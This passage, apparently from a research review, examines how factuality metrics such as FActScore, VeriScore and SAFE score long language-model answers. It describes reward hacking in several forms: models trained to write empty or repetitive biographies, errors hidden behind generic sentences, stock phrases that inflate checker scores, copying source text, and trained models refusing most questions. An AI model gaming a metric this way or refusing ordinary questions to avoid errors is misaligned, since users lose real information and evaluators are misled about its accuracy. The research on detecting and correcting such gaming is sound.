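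Designers have given claim extractors different instructions for hedged sentences. VeriScore's prompt excludes hypotheticals, giving "would be" and the subjunctive as examples, but doesn't specify whether "may have been" counts. Claimify rejected the sentence "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan", citing the word "could". The prompt in *VeriFact* (2025), which checks text about patients against their medical records, instead allows a claim to be "a hypothesis posed by the text" and calls for the full context. This suits medicine, because a suspected diagnosis is a different fact from a confirmed one.

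The evidence on how often extractors strip hedges is only indirect. Stripping the hedge from "She may have been born in Kyiv" produces "She was born in Kyiv", which the original sentence doesn't imply. Metropolitansky and Larson found that 99.2% of VeriScore's claims and 96.6% of SAFE's did follow from the text, so stripping can't be common across all claims. But they did not report hedged sentences separately, and the error rate for those could be high even if the overall rate is low. Song and colleagues noticed that their cheaper extractor sometimes missed small words and produced less specific claims than GPT-4 did.

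A small word can change the verdict on a claim. In one example from Song and colleagues, the claim was that parents "can" choose a baby's eye colour and other traits, while the search results said that they "could" in theory. Two annotators accepted the claim, and the third marked it inconclusive because of that difference.

Many evaluations skip extraction altogether and have a language model judge the whole answer, which exposes the judge to the hedge directly. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested what happens then. They collected 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong, and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the answer itself. Five models then graded the answers against a reference. These are the shares of correct answers, all written by GPT-4, that each judge accepted:

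| Judge | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it would have accepted without the hedge. It also rejected 88.6% of the wrong answers, up from 82.1%, so the hedge made it more likely to reject both correct and wrong answers. Human graders' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% without hedges to 87.0% with them.

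The effect can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. This judge had been fairly steady when given a reference answer, so tone may have mattered more here because it had none.

The size of the penalty varies a lot between judges, and all five are now old models. A later test suggests that the problem extends beyond factual questions. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score job interview answers. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, and every model preferred the confident ones. Three methods reduced the bias overall, but some models kept it or became more biased. An interviewer might reasonably value confidence, though, so this preference is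 weaker evidence of a mistake than the rejection of a correct fact.

A hedge can therefore go unpenalized under one scoring method and lower the score under another. A model trained against an extractor that drops speculation would gain by hedging its doubtful claims, while one trained against GPT-4o as a judge would gain by sounding sure.

### Why an obscure truth costs more than a safe generality

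Like FActScore, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". Song and colleagues merged the two categories after annotators had checked 320 claims against search results. The annotators judged 55% of the claims supported, only 2.8% contradicted, and the other 42% inconclusive, so about 15 of every 16 unsupported claims had no clear evidence against them.

The researchers investigated 15 inconclusive claims further but seldom settled them. Two were not specific enough to check, and the full web page confirmed one. For the other twelve, extra searches found only weak evidence against one claim.

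Amatya and colleagues checked how often VeriScore's verdicts match human ones. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims from biographies and general factual answers, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim, they could use only up to ten search results, not their own knowledge. If the results didn't settle a claim, they labeled it unsupported, as VeriScore does.

The two people gave the same label to 203 claims, and VeriScore agreed with them on 84% of these. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. These percentages imply that roughly 28 of its about 80 rejections were wrong. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims by design, so the 84% doesn't describe VeriScore's accuracy on ordinary answers. The two people disagreed on 22% of the claims they both labeled, which suggests that many cases were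 difficult.

The 65% figure probably understates the problem for true claims. In the audit, a rejection counted as correct if the search results contained no support, even if the claim was true. It counted as an error only if people could see support in the results that VeriScore had missed. So a true claim can be rejected either because the search doesn't find the evidence or because the verifier doesn't recognize it.

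The choice of source also changes a fact-checker's results. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that gave long answers. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

VeriScore accepts a claim only if the search results support every part of it, so gaps in the evidence affect specific claims most. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has three parts, and it fails if no result mentions California. "Jensen Huang founded a company" has only one part that needs support.

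Let p be the probability that a claim is true, and r the probability that the checker finds and recognizes the evidence for it if it is true. If false claims never pass, the claim passes with probability p × r. Suppose a model's claim about which laboratory Koval joined in 1911 is 95% likely to be true, but the checker would confirm a true detail like this only 60% of the time. The claim then passes with probability 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. The vaguer claim "She worked in several fields" might be 99% likely to be true and 95% likely to be confirmed if true, which gives it a 94% chance of passing.

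Adding the laboratory claim to the nine other claims from the start of the section gives an expected precision of 65.7%. Leaving it out gives 66.7%, and writing "She worked in several fields" instead gives 69.4%. Including the laboratory therefore lowers the model's expected score, even though the claim is almost certainly true by the model's own estimate.

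## Can a model score well while saying almost nothing?

Given the arithmetic above, a model could raise its precision by writing text that carries almost no information. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training two models to write empty or repetitive biographies and scoring the results with FActScore and similar checkers. They then built a correction called Core, which removes generic and duplicate claims before scoring.

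### Models trained to write nothing

The researchers first wrote sample texts about five people in two styles. The uninformative style uses remarks that are true of almost anyone. The sample for the French footballer Adil Rami includes "Adil Rami has life", "Adil Rami can move" and "Adil Rami has some impact". The repetitive style rewords one easy fact over and over. The sample for the actress Kalki Koechlin restates her Indian nationality in twenty sentences, including one that calls her "an Indian guy".

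Guided by these samples, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote more texts in both styles about 1,024 people, drawn evenly from groups that differed in fame and region. The researchers set aside about a tenth of the people for testing. They then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, OpenAI's much weaker 2019 model, to write in these styles when given FActScore's ordinary biography prompt.

Mistral's normal biographies scored 54.0% on FActScore, while its uninformative ones scored 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2 has far less knowledge to draw on than Mistral, but its uninformative biographies scored 82.2%, 28 points higher than Mistral's normal ones. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model needs at least one true fact about a person before repeating it can raise the score.

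A prompt can produce this effect without any training. In one example, a normal biography of Rami scored 81.5%. When the prompt asked instead for a tautology about him, repeated in different words, the answer scored 100%.

The gain from saying little depends on how well a model's ordinary answers already score. Jiang and colleagues scored answers to medical questions with the search-based checker SAFE. Mistral's normal answers got 83.4% and its uninformative ones 83.6%, so generic claims offered almost no advantage. Repetition scored slightly higher, at 87.3%. GPT-2's uninformative medical answers got only 49.5%, so saying little doesn't guarantee a high score.

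VeriScore, which checks only claims it considers verifiable, was harder to inflate with uninformative text than FActScore in geography, the only domain where the researchers tried it. VeriScore gave uninformative text 67.4% and normal answers 78.7%, while FActScore gave them 86.7% and 79.9%. Repetitive text scored 78.9% on VeriScore, about the same as normal answers. Selecting verifiable claims therefore seems to remove the advantage of empty remarks, but it doesn't penalize repetition, because a repeated fact is still verifiable.

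### Hiding errors behind generic sentences

A model that writes only tautologies would score well on a metric, but readers would notice, so Jiang and colleagues tested uninformative sentences mixed with biographical claims. They extracted the supported claims from normal biographies, had GPT-3.5 make about half of them false, and had GPT-4o merge the results into readable summaries. They then appended sentences from the model trained to be uninformative.

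| Biography | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Before planting errors | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| With planted errors | 47.7% | 41.0% |
| Errors plus 2 generic sentences | 50.4% | 41.5% |
| Errors plus 6 generic sentences | 54.2% | 42.1% |
| Errors plus 10 generic sentences | 57.0% | 42.2% |

Adding six generic sentences or eight repetitive ones was enough for the corrupted biographies to outscore the originals, even though they contained deliberate falsehoods. In the originals, 46% of the claims had already failed.

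If the filler claims passed 83% of the time, like those in the uninformative biographies, they would have to make up only about 18% of all claims to bring the score from 47.7% back to 54.0%. But on culture and entertainment, where normal answers scored 81.5% and the planted errors lowered that to 72.4%, filler that passed 88.7% of the time would have to make up more than half. This is consistent with the experiment, where forty generic sentences were not quite enough to restore the culture and entertainment score, but fifty were.

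### How Core chooses which claims to check

Core runs after an answer is split into claims and before those claims are checked. It starts from a list of statements that are likely to be true of anything in the domain. The list for biographies has nine, including "X is a person", "X breathes", "X exists", "X has some abilities" and "X is famous". A user can write the list by hand or generate it with a language model.

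The next step gives each claim a weight according to how surprising it would be to someone who already accepted the list. An inference model, which estimates how likely one sentence is given another, compares the claim c with each listed statement h. The weight is:

w(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c | h) over all h in the list

Taking the smallest value means one listed statement is enough to make a claim unsurprising. Suppose the model gives "Rami has a reputation" a probability of 0.95 given "Rami is famous", and no listed statement raises the probability of "Rami is a centre-forward" above 0.02. With natural logarithms, the first claim has a weight of about 0.05 and the second a weight of at least 3.9.

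A trivial claim with a small positive weight could still be included, so Core also uses a second inference model to check whether any listed statement implies the claim outright. If one does, the claim's weight is meant to be zero. (The formula in the paper's appendix does the reverse, but the text makes the intention clear.) Core then subtracts a tiny amount from every weight, which makes a trivial claim's weight negative, so including it can only lower the total.

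Core then uses integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the set of claims with the largest total weight, subject to two conditions. No claim in the set may imply another, which removes paraphrases and weaker versions of the same fact. At least a chosen proportion of the claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, because splitters sometimes introduce claims that were not in the answer. The checker then verifies only the claims in this set.

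The first condition alone would not determine which claim to keep when one implies another. FActScore's splitter might turn one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into "was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", "was the Command Module Pilot" and "was a pilot". Each implies the next, so Core can keep only one, and if all claims had equal weight it might keep "was a pilot". Weighting claims by surprise favours the full claim. If the year were wrong, the answer would then get no credit for the two safer claims.

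The weights also keep a model from gaining credit by naming every possibility. Suppose an answer says that a coin landed both heads and tails. The splitter produces three claims, "heads and tails", "heads" and "tails". The combined claim implies the other two, so Core can keep either the combined claim or the two separate ones. With equal weights it would keep the two separate claims, because two claims outweigh one. One of them would pass, so the answer would score 50%.

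With surprise weights, "heads" and "tails" each have a probability of 1/2 and a weight of about 0.69, for a total of 1.39. A coin can't land both ways, so the combined claim has a tiny probability. If that probability were 0.01, the claim's weight would be 4.6. Core therefore keeps the combined claim, which is false, and the score drops to 0. In general, Core keeps a combined claim instead of its parts when its probability is lower than the product of theirs. The two are equal for unrelated facts, but the combined probability is lower when one fact makes the other less likely, as with alternative answers to the same question.

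### The weights select claims but do not affect the final score

Core gives equal weight to every claim it keeps. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a short text calling Rami a professional football player, a centre-forward and part of a football squad. The ordinary splitter divides the text into nine claims, most of which say in some form that he plays football. Only "is a center-forward" fails, so the text scores 8/9, or about 89%. Core keeps four claims, three of which pass, so the score is 75%.

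In the illustration, the centre-forward claim has three plus signs for informativeness, and the other three claims that pass the filter have one each. If the final score also weighted claims by these marks, it would be 3/6, or 50%. Jiang and colleagues' published code works the same way as the illustration, returning a shorter list of claims for an ordinary checker to verify. Core therefore keeps FActScore's equal weighting for the claims that pass the filter.

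The correction still makes a large difference for the text it was designed to catch. These are the scores without and with Core:

| Domain and checker | Normal Mistral | Uninformative Mistral | Repetitive Mistral | Uninformative GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% | 82.2% → 0.68% |
| Biographies, FActScore with finer splitting | 53.9% → 48.3% | 75.9% → 43.6% | 78.1% → 26.0% | 78.1% → 2.16% |
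| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% → 61.3% | 84.8% → 29.6% | 80.6% → 14.5% | 70.3% → 0.35% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% | 87.1% → 3.41% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% | 75.8% → 1.68% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.23% | 87.3% → 1.76% | 49.5% → 0.0% |

Normal answers score higher in every row, but with finer splitting the uninformative biographies trail by less than five points. GPT-2's scores near zero suggest that most of its answers had no claims left to credit. Mistral's uninformative biographies kept 36.2%, either because the model still included some real facts or because some of its generalities were specific enough to count, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

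### Moderately vague claims survive

Core removes claims that the list makes obvious and keeps any that are less obvious. In the generic biography of Yo-Yo Ma from the first section, it should remove "well-known", since "X is famous" implies it. But nothing on the list implies that Ma has performed in many countries or worked with other musicians. Both claims are true and would have positive weights, so the biography would still score 100%. The specific biography, with its two wrong dates, would still score near 80%.

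Coarse claims pass Core's filter in the same way. "Born in the 1950s" isn't true of everyone, so Core keeps it and gives it as much credit as an exact date. If an answer contained both the decade and the year, Core would keep only the year, but a model can still get credit for the decade by leaving the year out.

The trick with alternatives also works if each alternative gets its own sentence. Splitters usually process text one sentence at a time, so they would never produce the combined claim from "The coin landed heads. The coin landed tails." Neither sentence implies the other, so both stay and the score returns to 50%.

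The list includes "X is famous" and "X is a star", which are false of most people. If a model falsely calls an obscure chemist famous, Core can treat the claim as trivially true and drop it without checking it. A list written for people also doesn't fit islands or medical treatments, so each new domain needs its own. The published code gives all claims equal weight by default, so unless the user supplies a list, it guards against repetition but still counts "X breathes".

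Core's scores also depend on the inference models that judge surprise and implication. Jiang and colleagues tried three models for the implication step, and the resulting scores for individual answers correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. This suggests that the choice of model matters little when removing duplicates, but they made the comparison on Mistral's normal answers, where there was less to remove. The comparison also didn't vary the model that estimates surprise, which has to recognise generic claims. They acknowledge that Core can't guard against every kind of text written to inflate a score, and that its quality is limited by that of its component models.

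### Do ordinary answers contain this much filler?

Jiang and colleagues trained these models to cheat, so their results show what the metric permits but don't measure how often normal models exploit it. Testing whether ordinary factuality training pushes models in the same direction requires evidence from models that weren't deliberately trained to be vague.

Core, which removes obvious or repeated claims, lowered the scores of the normal answers in the same study by at most 5.6 points outside medicine, and sometimes by less than one. This is a first indication that such claims added little to those scores. In medicine the score fell by 12 points, which could mean either that the answers contained more filler or that Core removed more good claims.

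The researchers also had one annotator rate 40 normal Mistral answers for repetitiveness and triviality. Core had removed many claims from half of the answers and few from the other half. Repetitiveness averaged 2.83, close to the rating for text that repeats a few facts in different forms, and triviality averaged 1.60. The paper reports that Core's removals correlated well with these ratings, but the two halves differed very little, averaging 2.85 and 2.80 for repetitiveness and 1.70 and 1.50 for triviality. With one annotator and 40 answers, this is weak evidence that Core removes the right claims from normal text.

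Some of the repetition comes from the splitter. FActScore's prompt encourages it to break a sentence into a series of weaker and weaker claims, so even a concise answer can produce duplicates. An ordinary Mistral answer about North Sentinel Island yielded 80 claims, including fragments such as "Despite the risks" and "In the 1970s". Jiang and colleagues report that its precision with and without Core differed by more than 80%, which they present as a reason to use Core. But the list also includes informative claims, such as that the missionary John Allen Chau was American, and a change that large could mean that Core discarded too much. The study has no human precision scores to check this against, because the researchers judged Core by whether it resisted manipulation.

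A newer comparison by Amatya and colleagues found more filler of a different kind, claims that were supported but irrelevant to the request. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, and versions of it trained for factuality. Irrelevant claims appeared in about two-fifths of the long answers. When they stopped giving the original model credit for these claims, its precision fell from 35.1% to 28.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 49.1% on more general requests. These drops are upper limits, because a human audit found that the relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

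Filler is therefore common in ordinary answers, though in much smaller amounts than in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. In the Llama biographies, the filter reduced the average number of supported claims from 12.0 to 10.6. An off-topic fact about immigration law would also easily pass Core's surprise test, because nothing in a list of truisms about people implies it. Core's optional relevance check addresses this by giving zero weight to claims from irrelevant sentences.

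### Neutral phrases and copied text

Measures that don't count claims have their own weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace, whose tests of summary checkers came up in the previous section, found their stock phrases by taking the fifth of summaries that each checker had scored highest and searching for pairs of words that were unusually common there. This led them to the phrase "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

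For four of the six checkers, replacing the summary with one of these phrases raised the score by more than 0.2 points on average. Adding a phrase to the end of a real summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace chose because it was striking, a checker called MiniCheck gave a score of 0.005 to the statement that water has "structural memory", and 0.49 to the same statement followed by "The document discusses".

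Dilution with true claims can't explain this, because "the document discusses" is a sentence fragment that asserts nothing. These checkers probably learned to associate certain wording with accurate summaries. One objection is that nobody writes summaries like this, so the checkers were never meant to handle them. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present such checkers as suitable for any document and summary. Their reply matters most in training, where a model may well happen to produce odd phrases that earn a reward.

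Later work has tried to close some of these gaps. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which covers models that answer from retrieved documents, cites Core but uses the user's question in place of Core's fixed list. It checks each sentence against the question alone and removes those that are trivially true. If someone asks when the chemist Anna Koval was born, "Anna Koval was a chemist" adds nothing, although no general list of truisms would include it. With this test, each domain no longer needs its own list, but a vague claim such as "she worked in several fields" would presumably still pass.

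The same paper found that models could exploit rewards for consistency with the documents by copying from them, and that common defences only moved the problem elsewhere. This failure differs from vagueness because copied text can be full of detail. Copying earns the reward because a sentence taken from the source can hardly contradict it.

Before publishing results, designers can also test whether their own metric can be gamed. *EditPropBench* (2026), a benchmark for carrying a changed fact through a scientific manuscript, does this with simple programs that don't do the task properly. One returns the manuscript unchanged, another returns an empty document, a third cuts off the later part, and several insert hedges without making any real changes. The designers set limits for these programs' results in advance and ran the programs before interpreting any model's score.

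## Does training for factuality make answers less informative?

Researchers deliberately trained the models in the previous section to write empty text, but a developer who rewards factual precision wants good answers, so any loss of information would be a side effect. Since 2023, such training has sometimes made answers shorter, but several trained models made more supported claims than before. Judges still liked some of those answers less because many of the extra claims had little to do with the question.

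### Preference pairs ranked by precision

To build their FActScore-ranked pairs, Tian and colleagues had Llama-1-7B, a small open model, write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. They paired any two biographies of the same person that had different scores, giving up to 45 pairs per person. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the higher-scoring biography in each pair more probable and the other less probable.

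Under this ranking, an answer with three true claims beats one with nineteen true claims and one false one. Chen and colleagues later noted that the more factual of two answers tends to be shorter because it lacks the false statements. They also noted that DPO exploits this difference in length and produces much shorter answers.

Tian and colleagues' own results don't show that loss when Wikipedia supplied the scores. They also tried a second version that needed no outside source. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from the model, and used the share that agreed as the claim's score. These are the averages per biography:

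| Model and training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, before | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% |
| Llama-1, Wikipedia scores | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% |
| Llama-1, confidence scores | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% |
| Llama-2, before | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Llama-2, confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

When trained with Wikipedia scores, both models stated more correct facts and far fewer false ones. When trained with confidence scores, Llama-1 made about 23% fewer correct claims and Llama-2 about 7% fewer, as one would expect if the models had learned to omit low-confidence claims. But on medical questions, training with confidence scores raised Llama-1's correct claims from 10.8 to 12.3 per answer.

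Human evaluators also counted the facts and errors in Llama-1's biographies and found that accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the automatic checker's scores.

Lin and colleagues, who developed FLAME, tested how factuality training affects helpfulness. Ordinary preference training, which rewards following instructions well, made Llama-2 70B's biographies longer and less accurate. Correct claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6 per biography, and errors rose from 26.8 to 35.0. When they trained the same starting model on factuality pairs alone, its biographies averaged 19.8 correct claims and 23.9 errors. On 805 varied instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the factuality-trained model to the ordinarily trained one only 40.8% of the time.

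Factuality-only training made the model more helpful, but by less than ordinary training did. Before either kind of training, the model's win rate against the same comparison model was only 27.1%. Factuality-only training also made answers 21% to 29% longer on three of the four test sets, though they were still much shorter than those produced by ordinary training. On the fourth set, biographies, answers became about 5% shorter.

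FLAME combines both kinds of training pair. It uses factuality pairs only for instructions that call for facts, and discards a pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. The full method produced 25.9 correct claims and 28.5 errors per biography, and won 51.2% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained model. It wrote a relatively short biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known person, while the ordinary model wrote a detailed one full of errors. Its biography of Ji Sung, a subject the model had learned well, stayed detailed. Giving less detail only on subjects the model has learned little about is a reasonable way to gain precision.

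The helpfulness result has not held up well. Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at its original size, and their version was again more precise on biographies than a model given ordinary training (54.2% against 51.6%), but it won only 37.7% of the helpfulness comparisons. Adjusting for answer length raised that to just 38.6%, so short answers explain little of the shortfall. They had to use a newer judge and their own reward models, because FLAME's are unreleased, and with only one training run they can't separate the effects of these two changes.

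### Chen and colleagues' three-part reward

Chen and colleagues moved from fixed pairs to online reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward was:

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

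The Leon Wildes answer shows why the third term is needed. It changed the subject to immigration law, but its long list of true facts would still score well on precision and detail. To see what each term contributed, the researchers trained separate models with different weights on the terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

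| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

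Under the precision reward alone, the model made 6.5 more supported claims per answer, but the judge preferred its answers less often. The answers had become more detailed, so the loss was in relevance. Adding a reward for detail raised precision and the number of supported claims again, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

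The relevance term undid most of the damage, raising the win rate to 54.4% with small losses of 1.6 points of precision and one supported claim per answer. Giving more weight to detail brought the problem back, with 44.2 supported claims per answer and a win rate of 45.7%.

The averages hide some differences between benchmarks. On the hard prompts from a benchmark called Factory, the model trained for precision and relevance made 20.2 supported claims per answer, compared with 7.8 for the original model, but still won only 47.1% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all of these figures come from automatic checkers and judges, with no human evaluation.

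In the same study, the researchers tested whether length explains the loss of quality. They first fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt, and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, though the new format, which has the model reason before answering, may have contributed. They then applied DPO to pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%, which kept the answers from shrinking. Supported claims recovered to 25.7 and precision reached 67.8%, but the judge still preferred the original model (the tuned model's win rate was 37.8%).

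### What the extra 1 in the denominator does

Chen and colleagues write that rewarding factuality alone taught their model to give much shorter, less detailed answers, but their ablation shows the opposite for the precision reward. This may be partly because the reward's formula divides by T + 1 instead of T.

The stated reason for adding 1 to the denominator is to avoid dividing by zero. The change also removes the most extreme shortcut, which is to make one true claim and nothing else. Plain precision gives such an answer a perfect 1, while the smoothed formula gives it 1/2. Under the smoothed formula, an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 10/11, and one with fifty scores 50/51.

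It also lowers the bar for including a doubtful claim, which is F/T under plain precision. With the smoothed formula, adding a claim with probability p changes the expected reward from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2), which is an improvement when:

p > F/(T + 1)

Under plain precision, the composer's birth year, which has a 0.80 chance of being correct, was better left out of a biography with 90% precision. Under the smoothed formula, the threshold for adding a claim is 0.75 if the biography has five claims, so the year is worth including. The threshold rises to 0.82 with ten claims and 0.88 with forty, so the year is better left out of those longer biographies.

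The answers in Chen and colleagues' ablation averaged about 40 claims or more. At that length the smoothing hardly matters, so it discourages one-line answers but does little to encourage detail in long ones. The original model's low precision probably explains the extra claims better. A model that starts at 45% precision can raise its score by adding any claim that is more likely than not to pass, and general truths pass nearly every time.

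Even with the relevance term, a model can earn more reward by changing the subject when asked about an obscure person. At μ = 0.1, a favourable relevance verdict adds as much reward as ten percentage points of precision. In their first run, Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this reward but without the relevance term. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it might not know of him and went on to explain what garden designers do. The precision part of its reward was 0.93. A biography at the model's usual precision of about a third would earn roughly 0.33, or 0.43 with the relevance bonus.

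### Rewards for refusing

Two other methods train on short questions with a known answer, where a model can avoid an error by refusing to answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It also gave smaller rewards for the right format and for reasoning steps that a knowledge source supports.

From the answer points alone, a model that is right with probability p expects 3p − 1 if it answers and 1 if it refuses. Amatya and colleagues point out that it should therefore refuse whenever p is below 2/3. The small models in the study almost never reach that probability on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

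In the main result, training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reduced its wrong answers on SimpleQA from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered five of the 300 test questions correctly both before and after training. Its precision on attempted questions rose from 2.1% to 2.8% only because it attempted fewer questions. Users benefit from getting about 60 fewer false answers, but the model didn't become any better at supplying the facts.

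Ren and colleagues also tested Tian and colleagues' method, which has no explicit reward for refusing. On a second model, Skywork-OR1-7B, it cut SimpleQA errors from 76.3% to 43.3%, more than KnowRL did. Refusals rose from 21.3% to 56.3%, and the number of correct answers fell from seven to one. On the Chinese version of the test, the error rate barely changed after the same training.

Amatya and colleagues then examined the KnowRL model released by its developers. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy on attempted questions was 5.7%, up from 2.0% for the model it started from. But it declined 93.0% of the questions, compared with 10.2% before, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

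The reward alone didn't determine how often the model refused, since a reward can favor refusal without the model ever learning to refuse. When Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL themselves with the settings in the paper, the model refused about 0.2% of the time. With the learning rate in the released code, or without the initial supervised stage, it ended up refusing nearly everything.

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the model what it knows. For each training question, they sampled six answers and checked how many were correct and how much they differed in meaning. They used these results to assign the question to one of four states, based on whether the model seems to have the knowledge and whether it answers consistently. The prompt describes this state in words, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus an amount between −2 and +2 that depends on the state.

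In the published formula, that second amount depends only on the question. The model gets it whether it answers correctly, answers wrongly or refuses, so a refusal has no advantage over a wrong guess. Consistent with this, Amatya and colleagues' reproduction refused almost no questions on FAITH's four test sets, although it classed between 17% and 56% of them as unknown.

### Five methods on one base model

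These published results are hard to compare directly because each study used its own models, test questions and checker. Amatya and colleagues trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of five methods and scored all the results with VeriScore. They tested FLAME, KnowRL, FAITH, FactAlign (Huang and Chen, 2024) and Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO. The table shows averages per answer for biographies and for general factual requests.

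| Model | Biographies: claims | Biographies: supported | Biographies: precision | Requests: supported | Requests: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 19.9 | 0.618 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 18.2 | 0.621 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 18.1 | 0.598 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 20.8 | 0.582 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 17.6 | 0.624 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

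FAITH ranks first on biographies by precision alone, but its biographies averaged three words, down from 274 for the untrained model. The answers had already shrunk to that length in the supervised stage, when the model learned from short reference answers to quiz questions, so the reward did not cause the drop. Dong and colleagues define their task as short answers, so asking for biographies tests FAITH outside its described purpose. Amatya and colleagues consider the test fair because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method for factuality.

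None of the other methods significantly raised precision on either set. KnowRL made answers longer and biographies significantly less precise, so a reward designed for short questions doesn't always make long answers shorter. FactGRPO's only significant gain was a small increase on biographies in a combined score that ignored irrelevant claims.

Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and present this as reward hacking. But that was the lowest share among the methods with long answers, so it can't show that FactGRPO's reward caused the filler. FactGRPO biographies with more filler tended to earn higher rewards, which is better evidence. Restoring the relevance term in a second run made no measurable difference. The judge preferred the new answers about a third of the time, which added only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

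This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that the relevance term raised the win rate by eleven points. But Amatya and colleagues ran only 400 steps of reinforcement learning, about a tenth of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They say their run tests this smaller budget, not the method itself.

The supervised stage helps reconcile the two studies. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it cut supported claims per biography from 10.3 to 8.9, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 14.8. In Amatya and colleagues' version, the supervised stage cut them from 12.0 to 10.3, and the shortened reinforcement learning left them at 10.1. Amatya and colleagues reproduced the initial loss but may have stopped training before any recovery. They also trained only one small model, once with each method, so their null result is weak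 evidence about the effects of full-scale training.

The released FactAlign model did better in a separate test under its original conditions. It made about as many claims per answer as the model it started from (45 versus 46), but supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. FactAlign's training labels depend on a score that combines precision with the number of supported facts. Amatya and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gain by retraining, though they used a smaller model and left out part of the training data.

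### Rewarding the facts that an answer should contain

Counting supported claims rewards any true fact, relevant or not. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a list of relevant facts instead. They sample eight answers to each question from the base model, extract the claims and keep those that Wikipedia supports. They then remove duplicates and unimportant items, which leaves a checklist of about eleven facts that the base model can state.

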